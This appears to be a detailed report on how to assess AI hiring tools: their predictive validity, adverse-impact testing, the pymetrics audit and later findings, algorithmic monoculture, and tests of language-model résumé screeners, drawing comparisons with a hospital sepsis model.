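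The next table adds weaker correlations and a second employer, who uses the same score only to reject the bottom half.

| Correlation with performance | Successes per 100 hires from the top 10% | Good applicants per 100 rejected from the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing by lottery) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.3 gives the first employer 21 more good hires in every 100 than choosing at random would. Critics can make it sound trivial because it explains only 9% of the variation in performance. Even a correlation of 0.1 yields seven more good hires, possibly enough to pay for a cheap test. Applicants benefit less, because even with a correlation of 0.3, 40 of every 100 people rejected for scoring in the bottom half would have done the job well.

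The benefit also depends on how many applicants would succeed in the job anyway. If 90% would, the same 0.3 raises the number of good hires from 90 to 97 per 100. An employer can't properly judge a vendor's quoted improvement without knowing how many applicants would have succeeded anyway and how many were turned away.

### Why data on hires can mislead

These calculations require the correlation between scores and job performance among applicants, but employers can measure it only among the people they hired. Those people have similar scores on whatever method selected them, and scores that hardly vary can't explain much of the difference in performance. This problem, called range restriction, can reverse the result of a study.

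Suppose the service centre's recruiters hire the top tenth of applicants by their own ratings, which correlate at 0.30 with performance among all applicants. The new test correlates at 0.25 and is unrelated to the ratings. Among those hired, the ratings will correlate at only 0.13 with performance, while the test will correlate at 0.26. The centre would conclude that the test is twice as good as its recruiters, when it is slightly worse. Once the centre selects by the test instead, the bias reverses and the test looks weaker than it is.

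There is a standard correction. If U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among hires, and r is the correlation among hires, then

corrected r = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

For the recruiters' ratings, U is 2.43 and the formula turns 0.13 back into 0.30. The formula assumes that performance rises with the score in a straight line, and at the same rate among people who weren't hired. Nobody saw those people's work, so only hiring some low scorers would test the straight-line assumption. Sackett and colleagues (2023) give advice on making such corrections in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. A buyer should ask a vendor for the figures before and after correction.

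Supervisors' ratings can also distort the correlation. Two supervisors often disagree about the same agent, and this noise lowers the correlation, so researchers commonly correct for it too. Bias is worse because it can raise the correlation. If supervisors overrate talkative agents and the test rewards talkative applicants, scores will match ratings well even if quiet agents solve just as many problems. No formula removes this bias, but the centre can compare ratings with call records and keep test scores from supervisors so that a high score does not influence the rating.

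Campion writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias", but concedes that a model trained on biased data will reflect the bias. The concession matters more for a tool trained on supervisors' ratings, because those ratings can be biased.

### What the published studies show

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), an American professional body, publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, whose fifth edition the American Psychological Association approved in August 2018. According to SIOP (2024), these guidelines apply to all selection procedures, including those that use AI and games. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises SIOP's 2023 recommendations, under which an AI-based test must be as valid, consistent, fair and relevant to the job as an older kind of test, and its makers must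 document it just as well. A vendor therefore cannot excuse missing evidence by saying that the technology is new.

Few studies compare AI scores with later job performance. Campion reviewed the research using the SIOP principles and the US government's Uniform Guidelines of 1978, and counted nearly 20 studies in leading journals since 2016. Several only check whether the software agrees with human raters. Those that go beyond this include studies of schoolteachers, managers, warehouse workers and call-centre staff. Campion puts the typical correlation with outcomes at about 0.20 before corrections. This is similar to the uncorrected figure for mental ability tests, which rises to 0.40 after corrections. Liff and colleagues found an average of 0.24 across five organisations, also before corrections. In the example above, that would mean about 67 good hires per 100.

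Campion concludes that the evidence is good enough to support using machine learning. This seems fair for well-developed tools that score interviews or work samples, though the evidence covers only a handful of occupations and Campion co-wrote some of the studies reviewed. The conclusion does not hold for personality scores. Campion's review found that machine-scored personality can match what people report about themselves, but no study had yet shown that it predicts job performance.

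*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studied job retention at three large employers in Mexico: a consumer goods firm, a coffeehouse chain and a clothing retailer. A WhatsApp chatbot asked 8,119 new employees to rate 42 statements from 1 to 5, covering traits such as rule adherence and collaboration. The employers had hired them before using the test for screening. They recorded whether each person was still there after 90 days, and about half were.

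Alidaee and colleagues trained a separate model for each employer and tested it on workers left out of the training data. They scored each model by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random worker who stayed above a random worker who left. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.855, 0.891 and 0.914.

Those numbers are very high for a short questionnaire. If the scores follow bell curves, they correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, about three times what Campion describes as typical. There are reasons to wait for a replication before relying on them. The workers already had their jobs when they answered, whereas later applicants had a reason to agree that they love following rules. Alidaee and colleagues did not check predictions against outcomes for those applicants. They also found that two models trained on separate halves of one employer's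 data ranked later applicants quite differently, with correlations of only 0.38 to 0.45. Models trained on all the data should be more consistent, but an applicant's rank may still depend heavily on which workers happened to be in the training data.

Studies of language-model screeners usually end before anyone starts work. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses "criterion validity" to mean picking the better-qualified résumé, and *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also tests how models respond to qualifications. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with AI interviews, tracked who passed later interviews and who found new jobs, but not long-run performance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports another experiment, by Jabarian and Henkel, that measured job offers, starts and short-term retention. AI conducted the interviews but humans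 evaluated the applicants, so the experiment could not validate an AI score. Campion still lists as an open question whether a general language model can score applicants as well as a purpose-built tool.

### When a validated tool moves to a new site

Most employers will have to rely on a study the vendor did elsewhere. A well-documented case in medicine shows how that can go wrong. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

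Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the standard alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of alerts were correct. Results varied between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83 in the outside studies that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites.

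One of the 2021 researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from clinicians who had already noticed the problem.

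Hospitals can tune the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above Epic's own figures, and the new version did better than the old one at all four. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many false alarms.

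Hiring tools face all of these problems. A vendor may have validated a test against retention, while the buyer wants good salespeople. A pass mark that let through a third of one employer's applicants may let through a tenth of another's. The Mexican study suggests that the ranking itself may not carry over to another employer either. When Alidaee and colleagues had each employer's model score the same 172,242 applications, the rankings from different employers were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.07 and −0.11), even though all three firms used the same test and were hiring for low-skill service jobs. Some of the mismatch is noise, since even models from the same employer agreed only moderately, but a warehouse and a coffee shop may also retain different kinds of people.

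Some tools probably predict performance more consistently across jobs and employers. Liff and colleagues designed their interview scores to work across jobs and organisations, and the average of 0.24 comes from five different employers. A buyer should still ask for the five separate results, because that average could include an employer where the scores did not predict job performance at all.

Hospitals also offer an example of the local check. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mass General Brigham hospitals ran the second version for nearly six months without showing clinicians the scores, before deciding whether to use it. The software scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied.

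An employer can run a hiring tool silently in the same way, but it will learn less than a hospital, which can check every patient's records, because it sees only the work of the people it hires. The service centre, with 400 hires a year, would have a usable answer in about 18 months, but an employer that fills five posts a year would need decades. Such an employer can still check locally that scores are repeatable, that the pass mark lets through a sensible number of people and that the test covers the job it is filling. To judge whether scores predict performance, it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, preferably from a study of the same job, with real applicants and an outcome it would have chosen itself.

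## Does the tool select some groups less often, and can a test before use show it?

A score can predict job performance and still pass far fewer applicants from one group than from another. An assessor can check for this without waiting to see how anyone performs, because the check needs only a record of who applied, which group each person belongs to and who passed. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to choose which applicants to count together, and records from pymetrics, which sells game-based tests, show how much the result depends on that choice.

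### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group that passes most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 30% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67, which is below 0.8.

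Luck alone can produce a ratio like that when few people apply, so the assessor also runs a two-proportion z-test. It measures the gap between the two rates in standard errors, the typical size of a chance difference. With selection rates s₁ and s₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, the assessor first works out the pass rate p of both groups together:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

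If the tool treated the groups alike, the z-statistic for the difference in their selection rates would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 45% give a z of about −2.2, which indicates adverse impact under this test. With 40 in each group, the same rates give a z of about −1.4, so the test does not flag the gap.

An employer with 40 applicants per group has learned very little from that pass. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.37 to 1.20, so the tool might severely disadvantage the group that did worse in the sample, or slightly favour it. Even 100 per group is a small sample. If the true selection rates are 30% and 45%, the z-test will detect the gap about 59% of the time with 100 applicants per group and 28% of the time with 40. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 160 per group. An assessment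 that reports only "no adverse impact found" omits this uncertainty, so a buyer should ask for the confidence interval.

In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 57% and 58% give a z of −4.5, though few people would call that gap serious. The EEOC's standard therefore requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z.

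The ratio also changes with the pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio is 0.84. It falls to 0.78 if the mark is raised so that 30% of that group passes, and to 0.69 at 10%. So a vendor can truthfully report that its tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, but an employer using the same tool with a stricter pass mark can fail the rule.

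### When gaps cancel out

A vendor with many customers has plenty of applicants to count, but adding them all together can hide differences between jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by some of the researchers who studied pymetrics, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs.

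| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against white applicants |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job shows adverse impact, with a z of 2.8 in one direction or the other, but the combined total shows none. Black applicants for the finance job were still selected less often, and the warehouse results don't offset that because these applicants did not apply there.

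Combining results across jobs can also create a gap that no single job has. Suppose 70% of applicants pass for one job and 30% pass for another, whatever their race. If three-quarters of white applicants apply for the first job and three-quarters of Black applicants apply for the second, the combined pass rates are 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants. The ratio is again 0.67, even though both groups pass at the same rate within each job.

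An employer can reasonably pool vacancies for the same job, though, if the tool and the pass mark stay the same. The online retailer with 600 applicants for each backend post might have 60 Black applicants, of whom 6 pass, while 94 of the other 540 pass. The ratio of pass rates is 0.57, but z is only −1.5. If the same rates hold across five such vacancies, pooling them brings z to −3.3. A small employer can get a usable answer this way, but it may take a year or two.

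### How pymetrics tested its models before release

In a sales paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it, and told customers that it "proactively" removed bias from each of its algorithms. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) described the company's method.

Each model learned to use 64 measurements of how people played to tell a client's high-performing employees from other players, and it received no information about race or sex. For testing, pymetrics kept a separate "bias group", usually of more than 10,000 players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group the EEOC recognises.

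The company's software then looked for the combination of measurements that best identified high performers while keeping differences between groups as small as possible. If men and women played one game very differently, for example, a model without that game might pass them at closer rates and predict nearly as well. While searching, the software checked impact ratios at a pass mark that let through the top 30% of players. It tested the final model at that mark and at one that let through the top half. Every group's impact ratio had to reach 0.8 at both marks. If no model met this requirement, a pymetrics analyst could ask the client to reconsider which employees counted as high performers. If there was still no model that met it, the company didn't release one for the job.

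This procedure is more demanding than leaving race out of the data. A model given no data on race can still select racial groups at different rates, because how people play may differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the job.

### What the paid audit found

Pymetrics gave Northeastern University a grant to check whether the company's process worked as described. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not make payment depend on a good result. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but they did not write or change the audit's methods or results. In the summer of 2020 the auditors read the code for seven recent client projects, one of which came with its full data. They also watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model.

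The code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use demographic data for training. The auditors then posed as a dishonest client and fed the software manipulated employee data to see whether a biased model could pass the tests. None did, because either the software flagged the model or the search removed the planted bias.

The auditors found that a careless data scientist could upload a model without running the tests, because nothing in the software prevented it. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

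The auditors also checked how pymetrics handled missing data. Players sometimes skipped part of a game, some groups more than others, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. If Black players typically score differently on a game, the median makes those who skipped it look more average than they are. The auditors filled the gaps using other methods and repeated the fairness tests. The results barely changed, and the model they examined met the four-fifths rule even when only the top 20% passed.

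The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they clearly stated the limits of the audit. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule itself or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or check the company's yearly tests on real applicants. They also had no direct way to tell whether the bias group resembled the applicants for any particular job. An internal study that pymetrics gave them found that people in every group were equally willing to disclose their race to the company. That was mildly reassuring about who was in the bias group, but the study did not compare them with the applicants to a particular employer, such as one bank.

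### Four years of real applications

The records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained cover 1,746 positions and run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they include the period of the audit. Taken together, they look fine. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. For Black applicants that is an impact ratio of 0.90, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported the same kind of result. (The 2026 paper's tables print 0.839. This appears to be an average over positions, because the same tables put white applicants below 1 as well.)

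Bommasani and colleagues argue against testing the total, because the EEOC's rule is meant for checking whether one employer discriminates in filling one job. They therefore separately tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
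|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is necessary because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms, or about four of the 82. There may be a few more, because the rule compares each group with whichever group did best, and in a position with few applicants a group can come top by chance. An employer under investigation for one job could not count on the correction, so the 136 may be more relevant in that case.

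The last column gives shares of applications, not applicants. Stanford HAI's article reports the figure as 26% of Black applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

The gaps were large. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the rate of the best-performing group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have gone through, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the average gap was 25 points. The 82 positions were also unusually large, averaging nearly 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other 690 positions the researchers tested cannot have averaged more than about 170. Some of those 690 may have had similar gaps but too few applicants for the test to detect them.

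After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Even combining positions within an occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact. The combined ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

Sex made little difference by itself, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, a combination of race and sex that the auditors had agreed to leave out. The method accounts for part of that figure, because each group is compared with the one selected most often, and splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate by chance. The result is still a good reason to test such combinations wherever there are enough applicants.

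All these figures come from the 40.2% of applicants who reported their race. The share is low partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted the problem, because they left out positions with too little data and could not count affected people who did not report their race. That is true of the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if the people who answered did better or worse than those who didn't.

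### Why the tests before release did not prevent this

The audit and the later findings do not contradict each other, because Pymetrics made each model pass the four-fifths rule on its bias group, and the people who then applied for the job were different people. The company matched the bias group to the job by language, by device (phone or computer) and sometimes by region, but not by occupation or experience. A model can select racial groups at similar rates among thousands of players from many kinds of jobs and still favour white applicants to one bank's analyst programme, if the programme's Black and white applicants found it by different routes and differ in age or education.

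Other causes may have added to the gap. Some clients set their own pass marks or asked for changes to the standard process. The audit covered the process used in 2020, and some models in the data are older. Chance also affects the test. With about 2,000 players from each racial group, a model that scores 0.82 at the stricter mark has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, and a search that stops at 0.8 tends to find models that only just pass. That error is too small to explain gaps of 29 points. A mismatch between the bias group and the real applicants could explain them, although neither study tested this.

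Pymetrics told the auditors that, as a second safeguard, it retested models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed. But a yearly test can come after most of a position's applicants have received a decision. It also can't check for racial differences in selection where the employer has not let the vendor ask applicants about race.

A test before use can do better than this if the assessor runs the tool on people applying for the job in question, uses the employer's pass mark, and keeps the results from the recruiters. Hospitals tested the sepsis model this way, but they had to wait for outcomes, which an employer doesn't need in order to check selection rates. For the reasons given above, testing may take several rounds of hiring for a job with 600 applicants. Until then, a pass on a vendor's reference group shows little more than that the model isn't grossly unbalanced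 among people in general. The buyer should at least ask for results from other employers' vacancies for the same job, reported separately for each employer. Gerchick and Akselrod, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union, warn that pooled data in published audits may hide stark disparities, and the worked example in New York City's guidance appears to pool data in this way.

### Rejected everywhere

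An employer could do all of this well and still miss a problem that appears only when several employers use the same vendor. If one firm's tool rejects a good applicant by mistake, she can try another firm, but that won't help if the other firm's tool makes the same mistake. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

At pymetrics, more than one company used each of 42 models, so some people who applied to two firms got the same score from the same model. This was rare, and more often the firms used different models that scored the same stored record of the person's gameplay.

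To measure the effect, Bommasani and colleagues compared two rates. One is how often an applicant gets "do not recommend" for every position she applies to. The other is how often that would happen if the decisions were unrelated, as when three different people apply to three positions and all get that result.

Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, but that is only about 21 people. The result for four positions is more reliable because nearly 36,000 people applied to four. Of these, 10% failed at all four. If the average 41.8% had failed at each position independently, only about 3% would have failed at all four. The researchers' calculation, which uses each position's actual failure rate, also shows more people failing at every position than independent decisions would produce, however many positions they applied to.

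The excess does not necessarily mean that the tool shut people out unfairly, because a good test would also produce some. A person who would do badly in ten similar jobs should fail ten valid tests. The researchers had no measure of ability, so they could not separate such people from the unlucky ones.

For comparison, economists in an earlier experiment sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had written the applications to be equally appealing apart from details such as the name, so employers had little to agree about. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often real applicants would be rejected everywhere if each employer screened in its own way.

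A simulation is more informative. Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. So people who failed everywhere they actually applied might have succeeded elsewhere. But when the researchers limited people to positions connected with those they had applied to, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing at all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

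An employer's own assessment can't show whether other firms using the same model reject the same people, because the employer only has records of its own rejections. The vendor has the other firms' records. A large employer could ask the vendor how many other firms use the model and whether the people it rejects tend to be rejected elsewhere too, though nothing obliges the vendor to work that out.

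### Do shared algorithms leave applicants worse off?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about firms sharing a hiring algorithm is mostly mistaken. A hiring algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether the firms share a ranking or use 90 different ones. Under a shared ranking, once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up becomes the second firm's top choice, so a rejection by one firm does not mean a rejection by all.

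In one example, two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, and C comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12. When every ranking is equally likely, C's risk of getting no job is therefore one in three either way.

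The same reasoning applies to racial groups. Even with 90 different algorithms, a group's members can all miss out without being ranked at the bottom by any of them, because they may come second everywhere. One biased algorithm is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than 90 separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, while using several may let someone through. If no algorithm is that biased, the shared one is the safer choice. They add that bias is easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to examine. The pymetrics study supports this last point, since it was possible only because a single vendor held the records of 156 employers.

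Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and one of Bommasani's co-authors, has argued that only applicants whom the software passes to a human recruiter have had a chance at the job. She wants firms to randomise some decisions so that the same people are not rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants rejected by the software also had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had one at the start of the season. They think most applicants gain little from being seen by a recruiter unless they get the job.

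They are right that sharing an algorithm does not by itself create unemployment, and the 4% is not a count of people whom pymetrics kept out of work. But their three-candidate example covers only one round of hiring. Real applicants keep applying for months, and it matters whether the same people are rejected each time. A year without work probably harms one person more than six months harms each of two. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking long unemployment to worse health, drained savings and fewer interviews later on. If a shared model's mistakes affect the same people each time, those people suffer nearly all of that harm.

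Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection to relying on a single algorithm, which concerns information. Several different algorithms of equal quality will together identify good candidates that one alone would miss, and they are more likely to select unfamiliar kinds of candidate. A single system that combined them all could do as well or better, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build it in practice. Employers have a selfish reason to care about this, because a firm that screens differently from its competitors can hire the good people they all overlook.

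### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A selection method with adverse impact can still be legal. Under American law, once a plaintiff shows adverse impact, the employer must prove that the method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). The federal government now disputes much of this doctrine and plans to withdraw its guidelines on it, though the statute remains in force. An employer's natural proof is a validation study for the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so employers may have had a sound defence for some of the 82 positions and none for others.

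A valid test can still be a poor choice if another method would predict performance equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates. Lawyers call such a method a less discriminatory alternative. According to National Law Review, the US Justice Department's view is that the plaintiff must identify the alternative, and that it must serve the employer as well as the original does, including on cost. An employer still choosing a tool has good reason to look for alternatives first, since changing the method is easiest before anyone relies on it.

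Suppose an employer can use a reasoning test, a structured interview or both. In this invented example, test scores correlate at 0.30 with job performance, and one group averages 0.6 standard deviations lower on the test. Interview scores correlate at 0.25 with job performance, and the gap between the groups is only 0.1 standard deviations. Test and interview scores correlate at 0.20. The employer sets the pass mark so that 30% of the higher-scoring group passes.

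| Method | Correlation with performance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Test and interview, equal weight | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Test and interview, interview counting double | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Interview alone | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The test alone is hard to defend, since both combinations predict better and have smaller gaps. With 400 hires, the employer could not reliably tell the combinations' validities of 0.36 and 0.33 apart, so it has good grounds to let the interview count double. Dropping the test satisfies the four-fifths rule but gives up some validity. The employer has to judge whether that loss is acceptable for the job, which statistics cannot settle. If it had planned to interview only those who passed the test, it must also count the cost of interviewing everyone.

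Software makes the search much faster, because a developer can train hundreds of models on the same data and compare them. Many will predict about equally well but pass different people. Pymetrics searched this way, dropping or keeping measurements until the gaps shrank. The best of several hundred models may owe part of its good result to luck, so the assessor should measure both validity and impact ratio again on applicants not used in the search. For a tool like pymetrics, those should be applicants for the actual job, because the company had already searched on its bias group and large gaps still appeared.

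Outsiders can seldom tell whether a vendor searched hard enough for a fairer model. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether one was available for any of the 82 positions, because they had not seen the models that pymetrics built and discarded. The auditors in 2020 tried a few substitutes and found none that was fairer or more accurate, but they did this for only one model and judged fairness on the bias group. A buyer can ask to see the rejected models, with the validity and impact ratios of each.

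The law may also discourage a vendor from testing for more than regulators ask. Wilson and colleagues write that pymetrics was interested in testing groups defined by both race and sex. It held back because regulators do not recognise those groups, and choosing a less accurate model to help them could have led to a lawsuit.

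## How is a screener built on a language model tested?

Pymetrics trained a separate model for each job on how the client's own staff played its games. A single language model, by contrast, can screen applicants for both nursing and welding jobs, with only the prompt changed. Its provider built it to answer questions on almost any subject and has no validation study for either job. The employer, or a vendor that sells the employer a finished product, decides what to ask the model and what form the answer should take, and both choices can change which applicants get through.

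Evidence from another employer's set-up is therefore less useful than usual, but new evidence is much easier to collect. A language model can read the same résumé 20 times in minutes without remembering the earlier readings, which a recruiter can't do. Most tests change one thing in an application and check whether the result changes when, and only when, it should.

Roy and colleagues ran an unusually full set of these tests in November 2026. They used 14 jobs from the Indian labour market in IT, law, medicine, hospital management and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé that met only the stated requirements. The researchers then removed the evidence for one, two or three required qualifications, or added one, two or three preferred ones. This gave 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, assessed each résumé 20 times,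 for a total of 16,800 evaluations. The researchers compared six output formats: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

### Does the model notice real qualifications?

A résumé that loses a required qualification should do worse. The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs it did.

| Model | Yes/no, one missing | Yes/no, three missing | 0–100 score, one missing | 0–100 score, three missing |
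|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

An employer that asked Nemotron for a yes or no would have learned almost nothing about missing qualifications, but the model's average score fell in every job once three qualifications were gone. This comparison slightly favors the scores because any drop in the average counted, however small. A score that moved at random would have fallen in about seven jobs. A lower score also affects an applicant only if it takes them below the cutoff.

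In their checklists, all four models reliably spotted qualifications that the researchers had added, but they detected from 26% (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek) of missing requirements. Checklists look like the safest format because a recruiter can verify each entry, but a recruiter who trusted MiniMax's would overlook most of the gaps.

Scores also reflect weights that nobody chose. The job description for a backend engineer listed database skills and automated testing as required. Roy and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS took off about 20 points for missing database skills and 4 for missing testing, while DeepSeek's score rose by 2 points when the evidence of testing was removed. An employer that treats requirements as mandatory should check that the model can tell when one is missing, then enforce them itself instead of relying on the score.

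Some of the models' mistakes are debatable. Fifteen experts compared pairs of the résumés, and about 20% of their judgements differed from the order the researchers intended.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* used the same kind of edits with 186 real job descriptions. Nine models had to pick the better of two résumés or decline to choose. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, depending on which model had generated the résumés. When they differed by three, both models were right at least 98% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was right in only 44% to 50% of pairs that differed by one qualification. Nearly all its errors were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a person then looks at the pair. The results for one qualification matter most to an employer with hundreds of applicants,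 since many of them will differ by about that much.

### Changing only the name

A screener should also ignore anything irrelevant to the job. The usual check is a name-substitution test, modelled on economists' experiments with fictitious applications. The assessor copies a résumé, changes only the name, and compares the results for names that suggest different races or sexes. The qualifications are identical, so any difference in the results comes from the name or from chance.

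Researchers have run many such tests on language models, and the results differ on which groups benefit. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that white names did far better. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had models score invented résumés. In their later results, which they summarise in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), women scored higher than men and Black men scored lowest. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps in favour of Black and female candidates.

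The 2026 studies had mixed results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the racial gap in an old model was reversed in newer ones. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked for salary estimates, which were higher for men.

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
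|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Find the résumés closest to a job description | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | Score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100 | With GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with white men: Black women +0.38 points, white women +0.22, Black men −0.30 |
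| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models | Interview or not, with details of the company | Interview rates up to 12 percentage points higher for Black or female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models from 2023 to 2026 | Phone screen or not, 24,024 pairs per model | From 2.1 points in favour of white names to 3.0 in favour of Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 | Rate, shortlist or rank | Shortlisting gap between Black and white names of 0.2 points, which chance could explain |
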